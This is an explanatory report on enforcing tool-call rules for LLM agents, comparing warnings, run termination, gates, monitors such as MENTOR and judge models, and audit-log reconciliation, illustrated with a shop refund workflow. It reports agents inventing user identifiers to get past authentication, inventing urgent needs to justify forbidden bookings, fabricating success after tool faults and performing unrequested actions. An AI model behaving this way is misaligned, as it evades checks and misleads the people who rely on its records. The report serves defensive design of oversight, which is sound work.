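Weaker models may try to get around an enforced check. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B invented user identifiers to get past mandatory authentication on τ-bench. Enforcement lengthened conversations and increased compute use, but did not guarantee that tasks were completed safely.

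### Warnings and forced termination

Elkoussy and Perez tested how much the response to a violation matters. They ran seven models 360 times each in three settings: no enforcement, blocking with a warning, and blocking that ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The tasks were the arithmetic procedures they also used for training. Each cell lists the results for no enforcement, warning and termination, in that order.

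| Model | Mean compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.717 / 0.623 | 32.5% / 30.0% / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.961 / 0.877 | 50.8% / 91.1% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.829 / 0.799 | 43.3% / 40.3% / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.867 / 0.530 | 55.6% / 78.6% / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.896 / 0.937 | 98.9% / 84.2% / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.823 / 0.739 | 94.4% / 71.1% / 64.4% |
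| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.891 / 0.724 | 82.8% / 76.7% / 59.7% |

Warnings raised compliance for five models and lowered it for Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, which had the highest scores without enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez write that termination was the worst setting for four models, but their compliance figures show this for only three.

The effect on correct answers was worse. Warnings produced an average gain of about two points, but they helped two models a great deal and hurt the other five. Termination reduced correct answers for all seven. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, usually reached the right answer by steps in the wrong order, and its accuracy fell by 23 points when the harness blocked those steps. Enforcing the order in which an agent adds numbers doesn't seem worth losing a correct sum, but a shop may want to block a refund if the agent never checked the customer's identity.

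The models almost never repeated a rejected call immediately after a warning. They did so after only about 4% of warnings even for the type of rule they resisted most. This measure overstates how well they responded, because an agent that rotated among three blocked calls would count as heeding every warning.

### Telling the agent what to do next

Anand and colleagues observed this kind of rotation. In one flight-booking task, DynaGuard, the LLM judge, blocked 50 calls in a row while the agent cycled through the same three lookups. The judge wouldn't allow the calls until the customer confirmed, which the manual didn't require for them. It also had no record of the calls it had already blocked. In another task, AgentSpec's rules correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and five runs ended without a flight.

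MENTOR, the monitor that suggests a permitted call, did better than these systems. The comparison also included Progent, in which a model writes limits on tool arguments and code enforces them. The middle column gives the single-run success rate, averaged across four open models and four sets of tasks. The last column gives pass^5 for one of those models, Gemma 4, on office procedures such as booking travel and installing software.

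| Guard | Average success on one run | Pass^5, Gemma 4, office procedures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 51% |
| AgentSpec | 50.5% | 62% |
| Progent | 46.4% | 47% |
| DynaGuard | 36.4% | 28% |
| MENTOR, advice in text | 65.1% | 72% |
| MENTOR, altered token probabilities | 62.6% | 57% |

These agents were less successful with DynaGuard than with no guard. AgentSpec did worse than MENTOR, but the quality of its rules can't be the only reason, since Anand and colleagues wrote them with the same translation process as MENTOR's.

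Commercial models also improved with MENTOR's text advice, though by very different amounts. These figures are pass^5.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Office procedures | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Doctor's job in a video game | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

The standard errors are about five to eight points, so Haiku's retail gain could easily be due to chance. Unguarded results also varied between experiments. Qwen3-8B's pass^5 on the office procedures was 45% in the main results and 28% in a later comparison on the same number of tasks.

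MENTOR mostly made the commercial models more consistent at tasks they could already do. The share of tasks they completed at least once in five attempts fell in five of the eight comparisons, including from 95% to 86% for GPT-5.4 mini on the video-game tasks. These drops are small enough to be noise, but an overly strict formula would also lower the share by blocking tasks that an agent sometimes completed without MENTOR.

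Advice can also fail if the model ignores it. In one video-game task, Llama 3.1 tried to give a patient food without checking the inventory. MENTOR rejected the call and identified the inventory check as the missing step, but the agent tried other actions, repeated the rejected call and left the patient untreated. The version that alters token probabilities prevented the call and made the inventory check more likely, and the agent then finished the treatment.

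MENTOR is cheap to run but can slow agents substantially. Using GPT-4.1 to convert free text into labels cost between 0.3 and 1.2 cents per task. Anand and colleagues call the delay per tool call negligible, but their agents sometimes made many more calls with MENTOR. For Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, multiplying the average time per call by the average number of calls gives about 58 seconds per task without a guard, 70 with text advice and 204 with altered probabilities. Some of the extra calls were presumably lookups that the agent should have made anyway.

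### Whether the block or the message helps

A rejection both blocks an action and gives the model information. *Reason Less, Verify More* acknowledges that some of the gain may come from its gates' explanations, and it didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would work as well.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) separates the effect of informing a model from the effect of blocking its calls. Qwen3-235B received the same information about a work order in progressively stronger forms. Its success rate rose from 34% to 62% with a checklist, 96% with a directive and 98% with an enforcement gate. The gate never refused a call, so the model must have responded to the information. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, success was 39% without help, 52% when the model received the relevant state, 49% with a notice it could override and 54% with a binding gate. Most of the improvement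 came without a binding gate, although only the gate guaranteed that no rule-breaking change went through.

A prerequisite can encourage unwanted actions, as happened with Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model. When a user requested a step whose prerequisites were missing, the agent carried out the prerequisites itself and then the step. The gate allowed every call because the calls were in the right order. In the shop, an agent that is allowed to close an order only after a refund might issue one that nobody requested. Restricting calls to what the user had asked for raised success from 88% to 96%.

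Timing seems to matter as much as content. In *PolicyGuide*, giving the agent the next step at the right moment often helped, but putting the complete workflow in GPT-5.4's system prompt, without the second model tracking progress, did not. On tasks the agent had to complete, pass^4 fell from 19.2% to 15.4% in airline and from 55.6% to 30.6% in retail, and stayed at 5.3% on a smaller set of telecom tasks. This favours putting a reminder in the refund result, even for an operator who never blocks anything.

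### Stopping after a side effect

Ending a run is safest before the agent has changed anything. If the harness ends the run after `issue_refund` has succeeded, the shop has no audit record, and a customer who gets no reply may ask again and be refunded twice.

Elkoussy and Perez warn that terminating a run partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. They add that the right response might be to block, warn, undo earlier steps or involve a person, depending on the case. Their arithmetic tools had no lasting effects, so the accuracy losses under termination don't include this kind of harm.

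A gate can cause the same problem without ending the run. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a kettle for a toaster, and the shop requires a stock check before any new order. The agent cancels the kettle and then tries to order the toaster without checking. A gate that rejects the order enforces the rule, but if the toaster is out of stock, the customer has neither item. The shop should require the stock check before the cancellation, which is the first step it might not be able to reverse.

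Once an irreversible step has succeeded, finishing the remaining required steps is usually better than stopping. For example, undoing a refund would mean charging the customer again, which is much worse than writing the audit record a few minutes late.

### Evidence on obligations

Nearly all of these results concern prerequisites or forbidden changes. The airline gates check a change before it happens, and Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C rules cover matters such as authentication and where a refund may go. Elkoussy and Perez's runtime checker doesn't enforce "eventually" rules, which require something to happen at some later point. None of these results shows how often an agent records a refund after paying it.

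MENTOR's refusal to end a run while a duty is open comes closer, but Anand and colleagues don't report results with it switched off, so its effect can't be separated from those of blocked calls, corrected arguments and advice. *PolicyGuide* reports a related weakness in its own system. In an audit of 18 telecom failures, eight occurred because the agent omitted a required transfer that was due between two scheduled checks.

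*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on what happens when an agent omits a required final step. It studied agents that had to report their progress. One configuration had a strict rule that ended the session if a required report was missing. Agents in that configuration completed 40.8% of tasks, and 22.7% of runs reached a dead end. Another configuration treated any response without a tool call as a signal that the agent had finished. Agents in that one completed 53.8% of tasks and had no dead ends. The instructions also differed, so the strict rule may not explain the whole 13-point gap. Results also varied by model deployment. Two deployments accounted for 110 of the 131 dead ends, and one did 25 points better with the strict rule. The study supports giving agents a chance to repair an omission, but it doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

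### An experiment on the same obligation

None of these studies compares a prompt, a forced call and an end-of-turn check on the same obligation. The refund rule would be a suitable test, with a simulated payment system so that researchers know exactly which refunds and audit records were made.

| Condition | After a successful refund |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | The model decides what to do under the rule in its system prompt |
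| Prompt and reminder | The refund result also names the required audit call |
| Forced call | The harness forces `record_refund_audit` as the next output |
| End-of-turn check | The harness withholds the reply, names the missing call and allows two retries |

The experiment needs the reminder condition to separate the effect of the block from that of the message. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects forced calls, so researchers could run only the other three conditions on it and would need a leading model that accepts forced calls for the complete comparison. They should repeat the test with `book_collection`, which better tests whether an agent can repair its own omission because code can't complete it alone.

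A test of enforcement should keep the wording and role of the retry message the same throughout. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes several end-of-turn messages for coding agents, some sent as user messages and others as system messages. Many of its checks send one message and then let the agent stop on its next attempt. A test of binding enforcement would have to keep withholding the agent's reply until the required tool call succeeded or the retries ran out.

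Researchers should count correct audit records and completed requests separately, along with duplicate refunds, wrongly withheld replies and cases passed to a person. If the check produced more records but fewer completed requests, it would be stopping work, whereas an increase in both would mean that agents were correcting their omissions.

The experiment would need roughly 1,100 refunds per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% skip rate from 0.1% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 5,300 per condition to distinguish 0.2% from 0.02%. The conversations should also vary in length, wording and number of refunds, because failures cluster in particular tasks and thousands of repetitions of one easy refund could miss them all.

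## Whether a recorded call shows that the duty was met

Enforcement can ensure that an agent calls `record_refund_audit`, but the call may not produce the correct audit log entry that the shop's finance team needs. A check that searches the trace only for the tool's name will miss most of these failures.

### The wrong order or amount

Suppose the agent refunds $42.00 on order 7731 and then calls `record_refund_audit(order_id="7713", amount=42.00)`. If order 7713 exists, the audit service would normally accept the call. The ledger catches this mistake by comparing order numbers and amounts. It should treat order numbers as text so that a number such as 00731 keeps its leading zeros.

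Anand and colleagues found that the scorer of SOP-Bench, a published benchmark that tests agents on industrial procedures, doesn't read the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, the agent has to look up details such as a patient's insurance status and submit them to `registerPatient`. The benchmark's simulated `registerPatient` ignores its inputs and returns the correct stored output for the patient, so an agent can submit the wrong insurance status and still pass the task.

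Anand and colleagues ran 35 of these tasks five times each. Among the runs that the scorer passed, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration whose inputs didn't match the lookup results. With MENTOR's text advice, none did, because one of MENTOR's rules blocks a registration that contradicts those results. An operator's test has the same flaw as SOP-Bench if it uses a simulated audit service that returns "recorded" whatever the arguments are.

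### Errors and lost responses

An audit call that returns an error doesn't fulfill the duty. Code can apply this rule easily if the tool reports its status in a fixed field. A sentence such as "Your request has been received" doesn't show whether a record exists. The tianpan.co blog post *Silent Success* therefore recommends structured responses for every tool that writes data. It also suggests logging the agent's claim and the tool's reported effect separately, with an alert when they disagree.

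Leaving the model to interpret errors is riskier. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6–26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication. The rate reached 38% for faults that returned partial data, but agents tended to report the failure honestly after an outright denial.

After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the audit service saved the record. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) points out that better reasoning can't guarantee the right next step, because the agent lacks this information. The harness can query the audit log to find out, or use an idempotency key so that retrying the call doesn't create a duplicate record.

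Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that combines the two:

1. The wrapper sends the call with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is ambiguous, it waits and then reads the external system.
3. If the intended result is there, it reports success. If the result is absent, it sends the call again with the same key.
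4. If the read is inconclusive, it waits and checks again.

The read has to check the contents of the record. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent records an invoice, and a fault can leave a row with missing fields. A check that only looked for the row would accept it, so the wrapper also compares the invoice number and the amount. For the shop, exactly one audit record would need to have this refund number, and that record would need to have the right order and amount.

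The experiment consisted of 300 simulated runs with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. At the high fault level, each call had a 35% chance of timing out after the request was sent, and smaller chances of other faults. The table compares two agents, one that retried without checking and one that used the wrapper.

| Task | Fault level | Correct final state | Runs with duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
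| Activate a customer | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| Activate a customer | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| Record an invoice | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

The invoice task shows why a correct final state isn't enough. At the high fault level, the agent without the wrapper nearly always finished with a correct invoice but repeated a write in about three-quarters of its runs.

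These figures probably exaggerate the benefit for an ordinary agent, because the comparison agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Each row also covers only 25 runs per method. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper (about 80% success against 72%), which suggests that the check matters more than the retry.

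In Wang's experiments with three families of models, verification also reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points on average, although the benefit varied greatly between models.

### Success without an effect

The published algorithm from Mansoor and colleagues reads the external system only after an ambiguous response and accepts an explicit success without checking it. But an audit service might queue the request, return "recorded" and then lose the queue in a crash, and the trace would look the same as one from a compliant run.

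To remedy this, the harness should look up the record by its refund number after every reported success. Some databases return old data for a short time after a write, so the harness should repeat a lookup that finds nothing before it treats the record as missing. The customer doesn't have to wait, because the harness can send a reply that mentions only the refund and keep the ledger entry open until the lookup succeeds.

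There is more evidence of false success for lookups than for writes. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research services. Eleven returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one of these requests. Often the service ignored a misspelled filter and counted everything.

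Their system, SilentGuard, catches such errors by sending extra queries whose answers have to add up. Suppose the shop's agent must check how many refunds a customer has had this year. The correct counts satisfy

refunds to this customer + refunds to everyone else = all refunds

If the service ignores the customer filter and the shop has made 24,000 refunds, all three queries return 24,000. Since 24,000 + 24,000 doesn't equal 24,000, the harness can flag the first answer as unreliable without having the correct one.

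SilentGuard's list of possible checks for writes includes reading the data back, but Dip and colleagues didn't test that check. *ToolGate* (2026), which checks results against written conditions, attributes 1.8% of its rejections to inconsistent state updates and 6.3% to success codes with empty responses. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents doing computer-aided design declared the work done on 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 attempts were silent failures. Enforced verification almost eliminated such failures. These figures don't show how often a typical audit service loses a record it has confirmed, so an operator would have to measure that.

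### Results that the model ignores

Some required calls are useful only if the agent acts on the result. Suppose the shop requires an eligibility lookup before each refund. An agent could make the lookup, receive "not eligible" and issue the refund anyway, which follows the rule about order but defeats its purpose. Soni's benchmark counts ignored results separately from skipped calls for this reason. The gate on `issue_refund` should therefore require a result of "eligible" for the same order, which is a simple comparison when the tool returns a fixed value.

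A warning is much less effective. Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on counting tasks in which the service returned wrong numbers. They varied what happened when a number failed SilentGuard's check.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The agent receives a warning | 70.1% |
| The agent receives a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
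| The harness withholds the number | 1.7% |

The agents noticed the warnings, since their stated confidence fell and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem. Allowing them to give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the number kept wrong answers to at most 4% on every model and cut them from 70.2% to 0.5% on three GPT-5.6 models.

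Withholding mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. With faults in a quarter of tasks, SilentGuard's agents answered 67% of them, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. If the tasks were refund requests, staff would handle the unanswered ones.

### Too little evidence for the action

An agent can also use every result properly and still know too little to act. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* that a coding agent can follow every rule about tool order but edit code before it has established that the change is needed. For example, it may have read the function it is changing but not the code that calls it.

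The ECLoop system sets evidence requirements for each task. A model reads the bug report and drafts a list of what the agent should examine before editing or submitting. Code then links each item to particular functions or files and discards any item it can't link. When the agent proposes an edit, code searches the trace for the required observations. If any are missing, ECLoop holds the edit and returns a list of them.

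On 500 software problems, ECLoop raised the share solved in one attempt by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across four combinations of model and coding agent. GPT-5-mini gained the most, rising from 56.2% to 68.0%. On 100 of the problems, removing the block but keeping the guidance reduced the number solved from 68 to 58.

ECLoop's evidence still consists of recorded events. The trace can show that the agent opened a file, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may misread it. After holding an edit three times, ECLoop lets it through and records which conditions remain unmet. For the shop, a similar rule might require the agent to have the delivery date and the customer's description of the fault before refunding a broken kettle. Code could confirm that the trace contained both, but not that they justified a refund.

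### Calls made only to pass the check

If a harness withholds replies until a call succeeds, the agent can finish fastest by making the call with whatever content the tool will accept. It might enter "n/a" in a required reason field. A plausible invented reason is worse, because a person reading the log may believe it.

In Anand and colleagues' travel tasks, the manual allowed business class on short flights only for an urgent business need. When an agent requested business class anyway, the booking tool returned a rejection that included this exception. Agents without a guard often responded by inventing an urgent need.

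MENTOR suggested an economy seat without mentioning the exception. In the one run where the agent still cited an urgent need, MENTOR blocked the booking because the traveller's request contained none. The shop could likewise require a reason to come from outside the model's output. For example, the audit tool could require the number of the customer message that describes the fault, and code could copy that message into the record. Code can confirm that the message exists and belongs to this customer, but not that it describes a fault.

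### Triggers that need interpretation

All these checks depend on code detecting when the duty arises. Suppose the shop requires the agent to call `alert_staff` when a customer mentions self-harm. As with injury reports, code can't detect this trigger by itself. Something has to interpret each message first, and the enforcement can be no more reliable than that interpretation.

A keyword list is the simplest option. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time and lets anyone see why it flagged a message. But a list that includes "kill myself" will miss "I don't want to be here any more", and may flag a customer who writes "I could kill myself for ordering the wrong size". In Anand and colleagues' comparison, AgentSpec's rules used fixed keywords and text patterns to interpret tool results, but the study doesn't report how many cases those patterns missed.

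A more flexible option is a labelling model like MENTOR's, which turns free text into fixed labels that the formal rules can use. Anand and colleagues tested several such models while keeping the rest of the system the same. The table shows pass^3 for agents running on Qwen3.

| Labelling model | Video-game tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 44% |
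| Qwen3, without extra training | 5% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2% | 44% |

The choice of labelling model made little difference in retail but a large one in the video game. With no guard, Qwen3 completed all five runs of 33% of the video-game tasks, so its pass^3 was at least 33%. A poor labelling model was therefore much worse than no enforcement. The results for the small trained model suggest that a good labeller doesn't have to be large. However, task success doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong, and the study doesn't separate missed labels from false ones.

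### Judge models

A judge model goes further by applying the rule itself. Google released semantic governance policies in preview in November 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, an administrator writes rules in plain language, and a model compares each proposed tool call with those rules, the conversation and the user's request, then allows or denies the call. In one example, a rule forbids automated refunds above $75, so the judge would deny a refund of $89. Code could apply that rule exactly by comparing two numbers. A judge is more useful for rules such as a ban on refunds to customers who describe damage they caused themselves.

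The product examines only calls that the agent proposes. If a customer mentions self-harm and the agent only replies, there is no tool call to judge, so the product doesn't detect the missing alert. The shop might get around this by turning the reply into a tool call and writing a rule that denies that call when an alert is due. It would also have to turn off streaming, because the judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses.

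*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, who warns that the policies' verdicts "may vary" because they come from an LLM. Sehrawat advises customers to review verdicts in a dry-run mode before enforcing them, and to use the policies alongside other controls. Google Cloud's overview gives no error rates.

Other judges have had substantial error rates. In Anand and colleagues' business-class task, DynaGuard blocked the forbidden first request in 12 runs and allowed it in two, and it blocked the invented urgent need in ten runs and allowed it in two. A judge needs the relevant facts in its input as well as a clear rule. In Dip and colleagues' counting tasks, a judge that received the results of SilentGuard's extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of sound ones. When the harness blocked answers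 based on that judge's verdicts, 6.1% of answers were wrong. When the judge did not have the query results, 70.8% were wrong, because the service's response contained no sign of the fault.

Critics object that a judge brings back the uncertainty that enforcement was meant to remove. Anand and colleagues argue this about LLM guards, and they concede that their own labelling model adds some variability. The judge may also share the agent's weaknesses. Xu and colleagues raise this concern about ECLoop, where the same model writes the evidence requirements and does the work. They suggest having a stronger or independent model write the requirements.

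The reply is that a separate, narrow judgement is easier to test. The judge only has to answer one question, without also having to satisfy a customer, so the shop can give it thousands of messages with known answers and count its mistakes without simulating any refunds. If the judge answers yes, code can open a ledger entry and make the alert, which then doesn't depend on what the agent does later in the conversation. The uncertainty is confined to one step with a measurable error rate. This argument is good only if the shop has measured that rate, because otherwise it has replaced one unknown failure rate with another.

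### What to measure in a deployment

For an interpreted trigger, the operator needs to know what share of true cases the detector misses and what share of other conversations it flags. For example, 100,000 customers might contact a large retailer each month, 50 of whom mention self-harm.

| Detector | True cases caught | True cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 98%, flags 0.5% of other conversations | 49 | 1 | About 500 |
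| Catches 82.4%, flags 13.9% of other conversations | 41 | 9 | About 13,900 |

The second row shows how a false-alarm rate that sounds tolerable can overwhelm staff when the trigger is rare. It isn't a forecast, because its rates come from Dip and colleagues' judge, which did a different job. The first detector would produce about 17 false alarms a day, which a small team could review. Since a missed case could lead to a death and a false alarm takes a few minutes, the retailer should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. It could, for example, alert staff whenever either the keyword list or the judge flags a message.

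Misses are harder to count. If one case is hidden among more than 99,000 unflagged conversations, staff who read 1,000 of them at random have about a 1% chance of finding it. The retailer would do better to test the detector on past cases and on messages written by people with experience of crisis support. It could also use a second, deliberately oversensitive detector to choose which unflagged conversations staff should read. It should run each test message through the judge several times, because the judge's verdicts can vary.

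The decisive test for the refund rule is the nightly comparison of the audit log with the payment provider's list of refunds. That list is the system of record, the database the company treats as authoritative.

```
for refund in payment_provider.refunds(yesterday):
    records = audit_log.find(refund_id=refund.id)
    if len(records) != 1:
        report("missing or duplicate record", refund)
    elif (records[0].order_id != refund.order_id
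          or records[0].amount != refund.amount):
        report("record does not match", refund)
```

A second loop should look for audit records with no matching refund. Comparing refunds with audit records doesn't rely on the trace, so it finds skipped calls, wrong arguments, failed writes and false success messages. It also covers refunds employees made without the agent. If the comparison finds three missing records among 40,000 refunds, the retailer knows how well its whole system worked that month, whichever mix of prompts, forced calls and checks it used.

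The comparison can't reveal an invented reason or a refund that the agent should have refused, because the payment provider has no data on either. To find such cases, the retailer needs people to read a random sample of refunds and the conversations that led to them.
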